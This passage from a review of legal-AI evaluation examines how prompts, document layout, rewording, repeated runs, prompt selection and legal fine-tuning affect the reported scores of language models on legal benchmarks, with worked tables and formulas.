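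Reasoning may not have caused the gain. The chain-of-thought prompt printed in the paper puts the label first, followed by a justification and a confidence score. If the models answered in that order, the justification could not have affected the label. The printed prompt also leaves out the category definitions and requires exactly one label per sentence, so other differences between the prompts may explain the result.

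The headline figure of 75.9% is at the upper end of what the method produces. Ten repeated runs averaged 74.7%, with a spread of 0.56 points. Fine-tuning the same model gave 85.3%.

Gemini's score of 5.4% almost certainly doesn't measure its ability. The score equals 35 correct answers out of 647, and exactly 35 of the test sentences have the label "other". The scoring program probably couldn't read Gemini's answers and recorded them all as "other". Gemini also got the same score with three different prompts, which supports this explanation.

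Yu and colleagues provide better evidence on when reasoning instructions help. They tested 19 models on decisions by Chinese courts, prosecutors and the securities regulator. The standard prompt asked for a complete legal analysis. A second version added six steps that legal experts drew from real cases: how the inside information arose, who knew of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. A third required the model to plan its own steps first.

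One metric was the share of the experts' items that the model's analysis covered. For the other, an LLM judge scored the logic of each analysis as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the table shows the average as a percentage.

| Model | Type | Items covered: standard → expert steps | Judge's score: standard → expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer-LLM | legal | 45.9% → 52.6% | 27.7% → 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | general | 66.1% → 71.8% | 68.5% → 89.0% |
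| DeepSeek-V3 | general | 65.7% → 62.3% | 80.0% → 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 65.8% → 58.6% | 94.8% → 62.7% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 65.7% → 55.5% | 93.7% → 59.9% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 63.6% → 67.4% | 82.9% → 84.5% |

The experts' steps raised the judge's score for all four legal models and five of the eight general ones, but lowered it for five of the seven reasoning models, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. Legal experts who read the weaker analyses found misapplied provisions and invented content, and thought the imposed steps had interfered with the models' own way of working. Letting models plan their own steps gave better results than imposing the experts' steps.

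The drops of more than 30 points probably overstate the harm, because the judge, DeepSeek-R1, may be biased toward its own way of organising an argument. It gave its own standard analyses the highest score of all. On the other metric, the same two models' scores fell by only 7 and 10 points.

An instruction to reason may be redundant for newer models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which covers logic and reading rather than law. One prompt contained only the question, another described an expert and a method, and a third required a single-letter answer. For the six larger models, accuracy varied by less than one point across the prompts. Even the single-letter prompt did no harm, because the models still reasoned before they answered. Switching that reasoning off, which was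 possible for only two of the models, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

Most of these models scored 97% to 99%, which left little room for a better prompt to help. But QwQ-32B had more room to improve and still stayed between 93.2% and 93.3%, so high scores don't fully explain why the prompts made little difference. For a current reasoning model, whether a paper states the reasoning setting probably matters more than whether the prompt says "think step by step".

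### What a written explanation proves

A model's answer may not depend on the statute it names, even though naming the right one may make a reader trust the answer more. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this in *Cited but Not Consulted* with seven open models. In one experiment, they kept the facts of a human rights case fixed and changed the question from whether the state had violated Article 8, on private life, to whether it had violated Article 3, on torture. The prompt told the models to name the authority they relied on. Six of the models named Article 8 in 80% to 100% of their answers when asked about it, but their verdicts changed between the two questions in only 31% to 59% of cases.

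An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a state can violate both articles or neither. The study's lowest figures are even harder to interpret. They come from a task in which the researchers replaced the name of a cited US case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text and answer options unchanged. The models changed their answers at most 21.7% of the time, but a careful lawyer might well keep the same answer too. The study therefore doesn't show how often the explanations were false, though it does show that a correct citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

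### Annotators' guidelines in the prompt

*Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of guidelines. GPT-4 rated how useful sentences from court opinions were for explaining a phrase in a statute, such as "digital musical recording", on a four-step scale from no value to high value. It worked from an almost exact copy of the multi-page guidelines written for human annotators. Its ratings agreed with the final labels about as well as those of the better ones among the 11 law students who had done the same work.

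GPT-4's accuracy was only 46%, lower than the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. It would have looked useless without the comparison with students. Asking it to explain each answer first lowered its accuracy to 40%. Every prompt in the study included the guidelines, so the results don't show how much they helped.

The explanations did reveal a problem with the guidelines. One category, "certain value", covered sentences that support even vague conclusions, and GPT-4 used it far too often. When Savelka and colleagues narrowed the definition, accuracy rose to 55%. But they found the problem by studying errors on the same 256 sentences they used to test the new definition, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

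### Line breaks and long contracts

A model's accuracy can also depend on how a document is laid out. In *The Hidden Structure*, Braun, Lilienbeck and Mentjukov (2025) asked two models 928 questions about clauses in commercial contracts, such as bans on competing. An answer counted as correct only if the "yes" or "no" was right and, for a "yes", the model quoted the clause exactly. The second prompt in the table moved the task into the model's standing instructions and described the kind of text it would receive.

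| Contract text | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plain text | 48.6% | 67.8% | 77.5% |
| The same text without extra line breaks | 47.2% | 48.1% | not tested |
| Page images read by standard text-recognition software | 47.3% | 49.0% | 56.8% |
| Page images converted to text with marked headings and lists | 47.6% | 66.9% | 80.0% |

GPT-4.1 lost almost 20 points when the researchers removed the extra line breaks, although every word of the contract was still there. Its accuracy differed by 32 points between the worst and best combinations of text and prompt. Two papers could therefore report very different results for the same model and contracts if they converted the files differently.

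GPT-4o's steady results could reflect either robustness to layout or a minimum score. If the right answer to about 47% of the questions is "no", a model whose quotations never match exactly would score about 47% with any layout. GPT-4.1 fell to almost the same level on the poorly laid-out texts, which is consistent with the second explanation. Separate scores for the "yes" and "no" questions would show which explanation is right.

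In *LLMs for LLMs*, Klem and Al (2025) worked on contracts too long for a small model to handle well at once. They split each contract into chunks, asked Qwen-2 7B the same question about every chunk, and used two rules of thumb to select the best answer. They also tried adding chunks that overlap the boundaries, so that no clause would be cut in half.

| | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
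| Separate chunks | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| With overlapping chunks | 26.8% | 51.9% |

The overlapping chunks lowered the score with the basic prompt and raised it by almost 16 points with the detailed one. With the basic prompt, the model tended to return something even when a chunk didn't contain the answer, so extra chunks probably produced more wrong candidates. The detailed prompt twice told it to reply "Does not exist" in such cases. Testing either change alone would have missed most of the benefit. The scores come from automatic comparison with the reference answers, a method the researchers found unreliable for short answers, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

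### The same question in other words

Judges in the United States sometimes ask what a word in a contract means to ordinary people, and some have put the question to a chatbot. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how far the answer depends on the wording of the question. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked in nine ways whether the insurance covers the loss. In a scenario similar to theirs, a contractor whose insurance covers "landscaping" installs a trampoline, and a child is later injured on it.

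Adding a negation caused the largest shifts. One prompt asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was covered, and another asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered. Between the two prompts, the share of scenarios in which the answer amounted to "covered" changed by 44 points for Llama-70B and by 46 points for its instruction-trained version. The 44-point change means that Llama-70B's answer reversed on at least 61 of the 138 scenarios. With the negated prompt, the instruction-trained version nearly always agreed that the loss was not covered, so it may partly have been agreeing with whatever statement it was given.

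Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because one wording asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 was more consistent than the open models and gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues also took the verdict from the first word of the answer, so the models could not reason first. The 44 points are therefore evidence about older models and quick answers, and current reasoning models may do much better.

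Rephrasing a question without adding a negation has a smaller effect. When Sadhu and colleagues tested this on five models, with 30 cases per model, the models changed their verdicts in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can also depend on the answer options. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered the options in three sets of legal questions. Relabelling or moving them changed average accuracy by at most about six points, but replacing the right option with "none of the provided options is correct" cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 87.3% to 51.8% and GPT-OSS 120B's from 77.6% to 46.4%. The drop is partly because the altered questions are harder, since the model has to reject every other option instead of finding the most plausible one. But when given the options without the question, Gemini still chose correctly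 65.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It must have used clues in the options or remembered the items, and either would inflate its ordinary score.

### The same question twice

Models can also give conflicting answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word and so give the same answer every time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this by asking each model 500 questions, 20 times each, at temperature zero. The questions were based on US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented.

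Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The companies don't publish enough detail to identify the cause. Their servers may add numbers in varying order, which leads to tiny rounding differences. When two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

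The 43.0% doesn't mean that GPT-4o changed its mind 43% of the time. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the others. If a model gives its usual answer with probability $q$, the chance of seeing both answers in $n$ runs is

$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has a 64% chance of giving differing answers across 20 runs, but only a 9.5% chance across two. An instability figure therefore can't be interpreted without the number of runs. The questions were also unusually hard, since the judges had disagreed on them, and the models would probably be more consistent on routine ones.

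Some 2026 models are more consistent, at least as graders. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between a model's own runs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. The sample is small, and a consistent model can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs of each spacecraft scenario it had failed.

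An average can stay stable while individual answers change from run to run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 general prompts ten times at temperature zero. Its verdicts differed between runs on 10 of the 50 prompts, but the same model won overall every time. That consistency is enough for someone choosing between two models, but not for a client who needs a reliable answer to one legal question.

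Some of the change in a model's answers after a prompt is reworded would have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often a model agrees with itself on an identical prompt and across two wordings. Among 25 models grading non-legal material, agreement was lower across two wordings than on an identical prompt in all four tasks. Studies of legal prompts should include the same control.

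### Choosing the best prompt on the test

Researchers who try several prompts on the test questions and report the best result will overstate the model's accuracy, even if no prompt is really better than another. Each result includes some luck, and picking the highest one picks the luckiest. If $k$ prompts all have the same true accuracy $p$ on a test of $n$ questions, the best observed accuracy is on average about

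$$p + m_k\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $m_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three prompts, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The correlation $\rho$ measures how consistently the model gets the same questions right across prompts. The table shows the overstatement for a true accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.5.

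| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 7.8 points | 2.5 points |

In Ku's results, the smaller model DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% on a 77-question LSAT with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference by a standard test. On the 1,037 questions from other LSATs, the same prompts gave 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. A paper that used only the 77-question LSAT could have reported that demanding a single letter raises accuracy by 17 points.

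Choosing the prompt on separate questions and then running it on the test unchanged avoids this problem. Klem and Al came close to this by choosing their prompt on five simple questions about 50 short contracts. Those make up only about 250 of the 20,910 question-contract pairs in their full results, so the choice can hardly have inflated the score. However, the best prompt for finding names and dates may not be the best one for harder clauses.

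If researchers have no questions to set aside for choosing a prompt, they can report the average and range over all the prompts they tried, including the ones they discarded. The best result can still be useful as an upper limit. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios, using the best prompt wording and a cut-off chosen with knowledge of the human answers. That figure is an upper limit rather than GPT-4's normal accuracy, and they argue that even 83% isn't good enough for a court.

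Comparisons between models also require equal effort on each model's prompt. If a company refines the prompt for its own product but gives its competitors' products a default one, the difference in scores partly reflects the work on the prompt. Using the same prompt for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, since the experts' steps in the Chinese study helped GPT-4o and hurt DeepSeek-R1. It is fairer to report two scores for each model, one with a plain common prompt and one with a prompt tuned for that model on questions not used in the test, each averaged over several runs.

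## Legal-specific training compared with newer general models

Legal training, unlike prompting, changes a model's parameters. Papers seem to disagree about whether it helps. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an average score of 0.68 for their small labour-law model, LaborLawLLM, and 0.61 for the best general models. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese test, four of the five legal models score below 18%, while the best general model scores 75%.

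Both results are credible. LaborLawLLM was trained on the kinds of task in its test, and most of the legal models in the other test were older than the general models they were compared with.

### Three kinds of legal training

In continued pretraining, a developer trains an existing model further to predict the next word in statutes, judgments and other legal documents. The model gets better at predicting legal wording and may pick up what particular statutes provide, but it doesn't practise answering questions. *Specialized or general AI?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes, for example, a Chinese model, WisdomInterrogatory, whose developers started with 40 gigabytes of judicial text.

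Instruction training uses requests paired with good answers from many legal tasks, such as answering a client's question or finding a similar case. It mainly teaches the model how to respond to legal requests.

Task fine-tuning trains a model on labelled examples of the task it will be tested on. The model learns which labels exist, how often each occurs and what format the answer should have. It can also learn how the annotators decided borderline cases, which their written guidelines may not explain.

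Continued pretraining minimises the first quantity below, where $x$ is a legal document. Instruction training and task fine-tuning usually minimise the second, where $x$ is the request and $y$ is the reference answer.

$$-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Instruction training and task fine-tuning use the same formula and differ only in their examples. A paper may describe a model as "legal" or "domain-trained" after either one, so it helps to check how closely the training examples resemble the test items. Many developers also use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This makes task fine-tuning cheap, which is one reason there are so many small legal models.

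### The early case for task fine-tuning

In 2023, small fine-tuned models could beat GPT-4 by a wide margin. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,748 paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions, which four law students had labeled. "Formal" paragraphs apply a rule mechanically, "grand" ones consider the law's social, political and economic effects, and the rest don't interpret a statute. The simpler of two tasks was to detect whether a paragraph contained either style of reasoning. GPT-4, prompted with a description of legal reasoning, had a macro-F1 of 0.46. LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model pretrained on legal text, scored 0.82 after fine-tuning on three quarters of the paragraphs. When the models had to tell the styles apart, GPT-4 scored 0.22 with the students' definitions in the prompt, and LEGAL-BERT scored 0.70.

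These figures probably exaggerate the gap. In the simpler task, GPT-4's F1 was 0.58 for paragraphs with legal reasoning and 0.57 for those without, which averages about 0.58 rather than 0.46. Perhaps GPT-4 occasionally gave an answer that was neither label, and the scoring program treated it as a third category with an F1 of zero. A single such answer would lower the average for that part of the test to

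$$\frac{0.58 + 0.57 + 0}{3} \approx 0.38$$

If this happened in three of the five test splits, the overall average would be the reported 0.46. In the harder task, GPT-4's three F1 scores average 0.46, more than twice the reported 0.22. With these averages, LEGAL-BERT's lead is about 0.24 in both tasks, instead of 0.36 and 0.48. When a paper reports F1 for each category, averaging the scores takes a few seconds and can reveal this kind of problem.

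The fine-tuned models still clearly outperformed GPT-4, but legal pretraining contributed little. Ordinary BERT, which has no legal pretraining, scored 0.80 on the simpler task after fine-tuning on the same paragraphs, only 0.02 below LEGAL-BERT. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from the labelled examples. This makes sense because the students needed weeks of practice and discussion before they labelled consistently, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

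*BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested a more basic skill. Its 11 tasks include quoting a given line of a witness transcript and citing the subsection that defines a term. GPT-3.5 averaged 66.3% on the version with the shortest texts. After fine-tuning on 9,900 examples, it scored between 98% and 100% on every task. The same program generated the training and test items, so they were about as similar as possible. The results therefore show whether a model can learn to do these tasks reliably, but they reveal little about how it handles other legal work.

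The researchers also gave the fine-tuned model 276 yes-or-no questions about US tax statutes. Its accuracy rose from 54.3% (150 correct answers) to 60.9% (168). The training examples included no such questions, so the result shows how far the skill of finding the right passage carries over to applying it, and is not evidence that fine-tuning fails on harder tasks. The gain may also be partly luck, since the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points if the two sets of answers were independent.

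In a later revision of the paper, Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024. Lawma, an 8-billion-parameter model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had lightly trained on legal tasks, substantially outperformed the far larger GPT-4 on some of them. The revision also shows that such an advantage can shrink quickly. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 94.4% on the short text-handling tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.0%. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had scored more than 30 points higher than its untuned version, but less than three points higher than Claude. The test had been online for months before the two newer models' training cutoffs, so contamination may have raised their scores.

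### A small contract model against large general ones

Newer general models are a harder comparison for legal-specific models. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, tested Olava Extract, a contract model from their employer, the legal software company Onit. Each model extracted 26 items, such as the governing law, the payment term and any limits on liability, from the full text of each of 24 contracts. The table shows four of the six models, with precision and recall calculated across all items combined.

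| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.812 | 0.874 | 0.812 | $0.018 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.796 | $0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.777 | 0.862 | 0.794 | $0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.686 | 0.902 | 0.769 | $0.262 |

Olava Extract's lead of 0.016 is too small to show that it is more accurate than Gemini. About 60% of the lead comes from one item, the renewal notice period, on which Gemini had an F1 of 0.75 and every other model had 1.00. Only about a quarter of the contracts in the training data contain such a period. If the test contracts are similar, one or two mistakes among a few contracts produced most of the lead. Lincoln and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests.

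A tie at a tenth of the cost would still be impressive, but the $0.018 per contract assumes that a company processes many contracts at once on its own hardware. When contracts were processed one at a time, Olava Extract cost $0.147 per contract, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro at $0.149.

Olava Extract's developers also trained it on 89,517 labels in the test's output format, while the general models got a description of the format but no solved examples. Knowing the conventions helps on the items that required an exact match with the reference label. Adding a few solved examples to the general models' prompts would show how much of the difference is legal skill. A large general model produced the training labels, and other language models filtered out bad ones. The study therefore shows that a small model can learn to do a large model's work at lower cost, but it doesn't show that companies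 no longer need large models.

### Where the labour-law model improved

LaborLawLLM helps isolate the effect of training because Lan and colleagues also tested the model they started from, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on 51,236 examples covering the main skills in their 12-task benchmark. Six of the tasks have fixed answers: reciting statutes, answering two kinds of exam question, naming the type of case, listing the benefits at stake and identifying the parties. The other six require freer text, such as summarising the claims or analysing the case. The table shows the average for each group.

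| Model | Six fixed-answer tasks | Six free-text tasks | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| LaborLawLLM, after training | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v3-0324, general | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| WisdomInterrogatory, best earlier legal model | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The training raised the average on fixed-answer tasks by 0.36 but didn't raise the average on free-text tasks, where some scores rose and others fell. The score for predicting which statutes the court would cite rose from 0.29 to 0.43, while the score for identifying the worker's claims fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The score for naming the statute for an invented scenario fell from 0.22 to 0.11. Lan and colleagues think formatting caused this last drop, because their model cites statutes briefly and the metric, a version of ROUGE, compares the answer with the full text.

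A law firm that needs to sort thousands of labour cases by type might therefore find LaborLawLLM very useful, since it classified 99% of cases correctly. On these figures, DeepSeek would be the better choice for help with a written analysis. The overall average of 0.68 does not show this difference.

LaborLawLLM also answered all 177 single-choice exam questions correctly, while the best general model got 88%. The questions came from past national exams, and the training data also included exam-style questions. Lan and colleagues kept the test items separate, but past exam questions tend to reappear in practice material with small changes. A small model's perfect score on public exam questions is therefore a reason to check its training data for near-duplicates.

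The best earlier legal model's score of 0.29 probably understates the legal knowledge in these models. On the single-choice questions, seven of the eight earlier legal models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, including one that scored zero. The scoring program gave no credit for answers it couldn't read, so the low scores partly reflect a failure to follow the required format.

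### Broad legal models

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models on 649 Chinese legal questions, some from real users and some in the style of the judicial exam. Experts wrote a rubric for each question, with deductions for errors. The table shows all five legal models and four of the general ones. The hard subset is the 117 questions on which no model reached 75%.

| Model | Type | All questions | Hard subset |
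|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | general | 75.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| LegalOne-8B | legal | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 59.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 56.4% | 40.1% |
| Farui-Plus | legal | 17.9% | 5.5% |
| LawLLM-7B | legal | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| SaulLM-54B | legal | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| Saul-7B | legal | 5.7% | 0.5% |

Chen and colleagues point out that most of the legal models came out earlier than the general ones, which also benefit from greater size and newer training methods, so the bottom four rows don't show that legal training makes models worse. The two Saul models have a further disadvantage because their developers built them mainly for legal systems outside China. A score of 9% on questions in Chinese about Chinese law is almost no guide to how SaulLM-54B would handle an American contract.

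LegalOne-8B, a recent legal model, ranks eighth despite its small size, ahead of GPT-5.2 and several DeepSeek models. On the hard subset, it drops to twelfth, behind GPT-5.2. Several of the benchmark's creators also developed LegalOne. Even without favouring its own model, a team that builds both a model and a test may have the same idea of a good answer in mind for each, so a result from an unconnected group would be more convincing.

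The study also can't show how much legal training contributed to LegalOne's 65.1%, because it didn't test LegalOne's base model or a similarly small general model. Kimi K2.6 might be ahead because it is larger, because it is newer, or because broad training works better than legal training.

Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4 did best on most of their Chinese legal tasks, but not on predicting criminal charges. The table shows six of their eight models. The accuracy figures for predicting charges are based on CAIL2018, a large dataset of Chinese criminal cases.

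| Model | Type | Charge, accuracy | Law articles, F1 | Finding people, places and items, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuziMingcha | legal | 83% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Baichuan2-7B | general | 80% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| WisdomInterrogatory | legal | 69% | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT | general | 69% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | general | 67% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| GLM2-6B | general | 51% | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Comparisons between legal models and newer general models can support arguments for or against legal training. FuziMingcha, which was built on ChatGLM-6B, is 32 points better at predicting charges than that model's successor, GLM2-6B. But WisdomInterrogatory, which was built on the first Baichuan model, is 11 points worse than Baichuan2-7B. Neither comparison isolates the effect of legal training, because the newer general models also differ from the ones the legal models were built on.

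FuziMingcha may also have had an advantage on CAIL2018. Its training data included many Chinese judgments, and the CAIL2018 cases come from the courts' public website, so some of them could have been in that data. Its success with criminal charges didn't carry over to labour law. In the test by Lan and colleagues, it named the right type of case only 11% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing among the 12 types. Answers in the wrong format may explain part of the low score.

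### Separating legal training from the age of the model

When a legal model loses to a newer general one, the base model's score can show why. Let $L$ be the legal model's score, $B$ the score of the model its developers started from, and $N$ the score of the newer general model. The gap is then

$$N - L = (N - B) - (L - B)$$

The first bracket is the benefit of using a newer or larger model, and the second is the benefit of the legal training. In the labour-law test, switching from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek added 0.10 to the score and the training added 0.17, so LaborLawLLM scored 0.07 higher than DeepSeek. On the free-text tasks alone, switching to DeepSeek added 0.08, while the training lowered the score by 0.01. If a paper doesn't report $B$, its readers can't tell whether a low score comes from bad legal training or an old base model.

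Model age matters in the labour-law test. The eight earlier legal models date from 2023, and none matched Qwen2.5-7B, a newer general model that is no larger than most of them. But a newer base isn't enough by itself, since Llama-3.1-8B, also newer than the legal models, averaged only 0.20, below four of them. The most likely reason is that it is much less focused on Chinese than Qwen is. A developer who wants a model for Chinese law may therefore gain more from choosing a recent base model with good Chinese than from training an old one on legal text.

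The most informative study would report results for the base model before and after legal training, and for a current general model given a few solved examples in its prompt. It would also take some test items from a source not used in the training data. Of the studies here, Lan and colleagues' comes closest, although the strongest general models in its comparison were already several months old when the paper appeared.

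### General models on the bar exam

Results on the US bar exam give a rough idea of how fast general models improved without specializing in law. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 placed GPT-3.5 at around the bottom 10% of test-takers on a simulated exam and GPT-4 at around the top 10%. None of the legal training methods described above has produced as large a gain on such a broad exam.

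The top-10% figure soon became controversial. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis by Martínez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who take the exam in July, and slightly below the middle of those who went on to qualify as lawyers. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of the qualified group. The reanalysis changed only the comparison group, not GPT-4's answers or the fact that it passed. The same score ranks much higher among people who are retaking the exam than among people who passed it, so a percentile is hard to interpret unless the paper describes the comparison group.

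The written parts are also closer to legal work than the multiple-choice part. GPT-4 did worse on them, which fits newer tests, where models tend to do better at choosing an answer than at writing a complete one.

Fernandes and colleagues tried to get similar multiple-choice results from two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, by fine-tuning them on up to 1,514 practice questions. They tested many combinations of prompt and answer format on the same practice exam that researchers had used for GPT-4. Llama 3's average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 52.5% after training on 20 questions from each of the seven areas of law, and training on more questions didn't raise it further.

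Most of that gain came from producing answers the scoring program could read. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of readable answers} \times \text{accuracy on readable answers}$$

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Model | Training questions per area | Unreadable answers | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
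| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 30.5% | 35.8% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 12.5% | 46.1% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | under 5% | 52.5% | 53–55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 42.7% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 31.0% | 21.9% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | under 5% | 34.1% | 34–36% |

Llama 3's accuracy rose by almost 17 points overall, but by no more than about four points on the answers that the program could read. The 140 practice questions apparently didn't teach the model much law, which is unsurprising given how few there were. A large gain from very few training examples usually means that the model has learned the answer format. The simplest check is to compare how many answers the program could read before and after training.

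The best single combination for Llama 3 scored 62% before fine-tuning and 67% after, close to the human average of 67.5%. These are the highest of many results, so luck probably raised both scores somewhat. GPT-4 had passed the exam two years earlier without fine-tuning on it.

The bar exam is less useful for comparing current models because its questions and many explanations of them are online, and because a model that passes comfortably can still fail most tasks that require complete written work. Recent results on other exams, such as Ku's on the LSAT, suggest that general models have kept improving. On the exam-style questions in Chen and colleagues' test, which require written answers, the general model Kimi K2.6 scored 81.6% and the legal model LegalOne-8B scored 71.1%.

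A claim that a legal model "beats GPT-4" should therefore include the date of the comparison, because a lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence that the legal model would still be ahead of a general model released three years later. In 2023, LEGAL-BERT led GPT-4 by about 0.24, even with the corrected averages. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.02 of a contract model trained on almost 90,000 labels. The two gaps don't measure how much general models improved, because the first comparison involved sorting judicial reasoning and the second involved extracting contract terms.

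## How much of the spread each factor explains

Nobody seems to have published a regression of all published legal evaluation scores on task, model, prompt and metric, which would be one way to estimate how much of the spread each factor explains. The existing studies probably couldn't support such an analysis.

### Why published scores can't be pooled

An all-pass score of 40% and a macro-F1 of 0.40 look similar but measure different things. Using only papers that report accuracy would avoid this problem but exclude most of the data. Kelsall and colleagues found that 43 of the 140 papers they reviewed reported accuracy, which is fewer than one per area of law.

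Task and model date also move together. In 2023, researchers mostly gave GPT-4 short questions, and it averaged 89.9% on the conclusion tasks in *LegalBench*. Three years later, Claude Opus 4.8 fully passed 42.9% of a set of long research questions. A regression on these scores could easily conclude that models are getting worse. Adding a measure of task difficulty would help only in part. If difficulty and date have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of each one's estimated effect grows by a factor of

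$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the factor is 2.3, and it would take about five times as many studies to make up for it.

Published results are also a selected sample. Three companies discussed in this report, Aethis, Onit and Isaacus, each published a comparison that their own product won. Those results may be accurate, but outsiders don't see any comparisons that a company ran and lost.

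Finally, a meta-analysis usually weights each result by $1/SE^2$, so that precise results count for more, but few papers report a standard error (SE). A reader can calculate the standard error of an accuracy score from the score and the number of items, but for macro-F1 or a rubric score they need the results for each item.

The spreadsheet behind the Kelsall review, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Legal Use Cases* (2025), records results only as whether the models "performed well or poorly". Readers can use it to check whether some tasks get more favourable verdicts than others, but not to calculate how many points of accuracy any factor accounts for, because "well" depends on what each study expected.

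### Splitting 52 scores from one benchmark

A single study that varies several factors at once avoids most of these problems. In Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues ran 13 models on the same 413 questions with and without search tools, and scored every answer by both all-pass and weighted pass. That gives 13 × 2 × 2 = 52 scores.

A variance decomposition measures how far the scores lie from their overall average and divides that distance among the factors. The overall average, $\bar{y}$, is 40.96, and the total to divide is the sum of squared distances from it:

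$$SS_{\text{total}} = \sum_{k=1}^{52}(y_k - \bar{y})^2 = 42{,}153$$

For the scoring rule, the 26 all-pass scores average 15.94 and the 26 weighted scores average 65.98, so each group is 25.02 points from the overall average. If nothing but the scoring rule mattered, every score would equal its group's average, and the sum of squares would be

$$SS_{\text{scoring}} = 52 \times 25.02^2 \approx 32{,}555$$

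The 26 scores with tools average 52.98 and the 26 without them 28.94, each 12.02 points from the overall average:

$$SS_{\text{tools}} = 52 \times 12.02^2 \approx 7{,}510$$

Each model has four scores. Their average runs from 31.35 for GPT-5.4-mini to 50.00 for Claude Opus 4.8. Writing $\bar{y}_m$ for the average of model $m$,

$$SS_{\text{model}} = 4\sum_{m=1}^{13}(\bar{y}_m - \bar{y})^2 \approx 1{,}406$$

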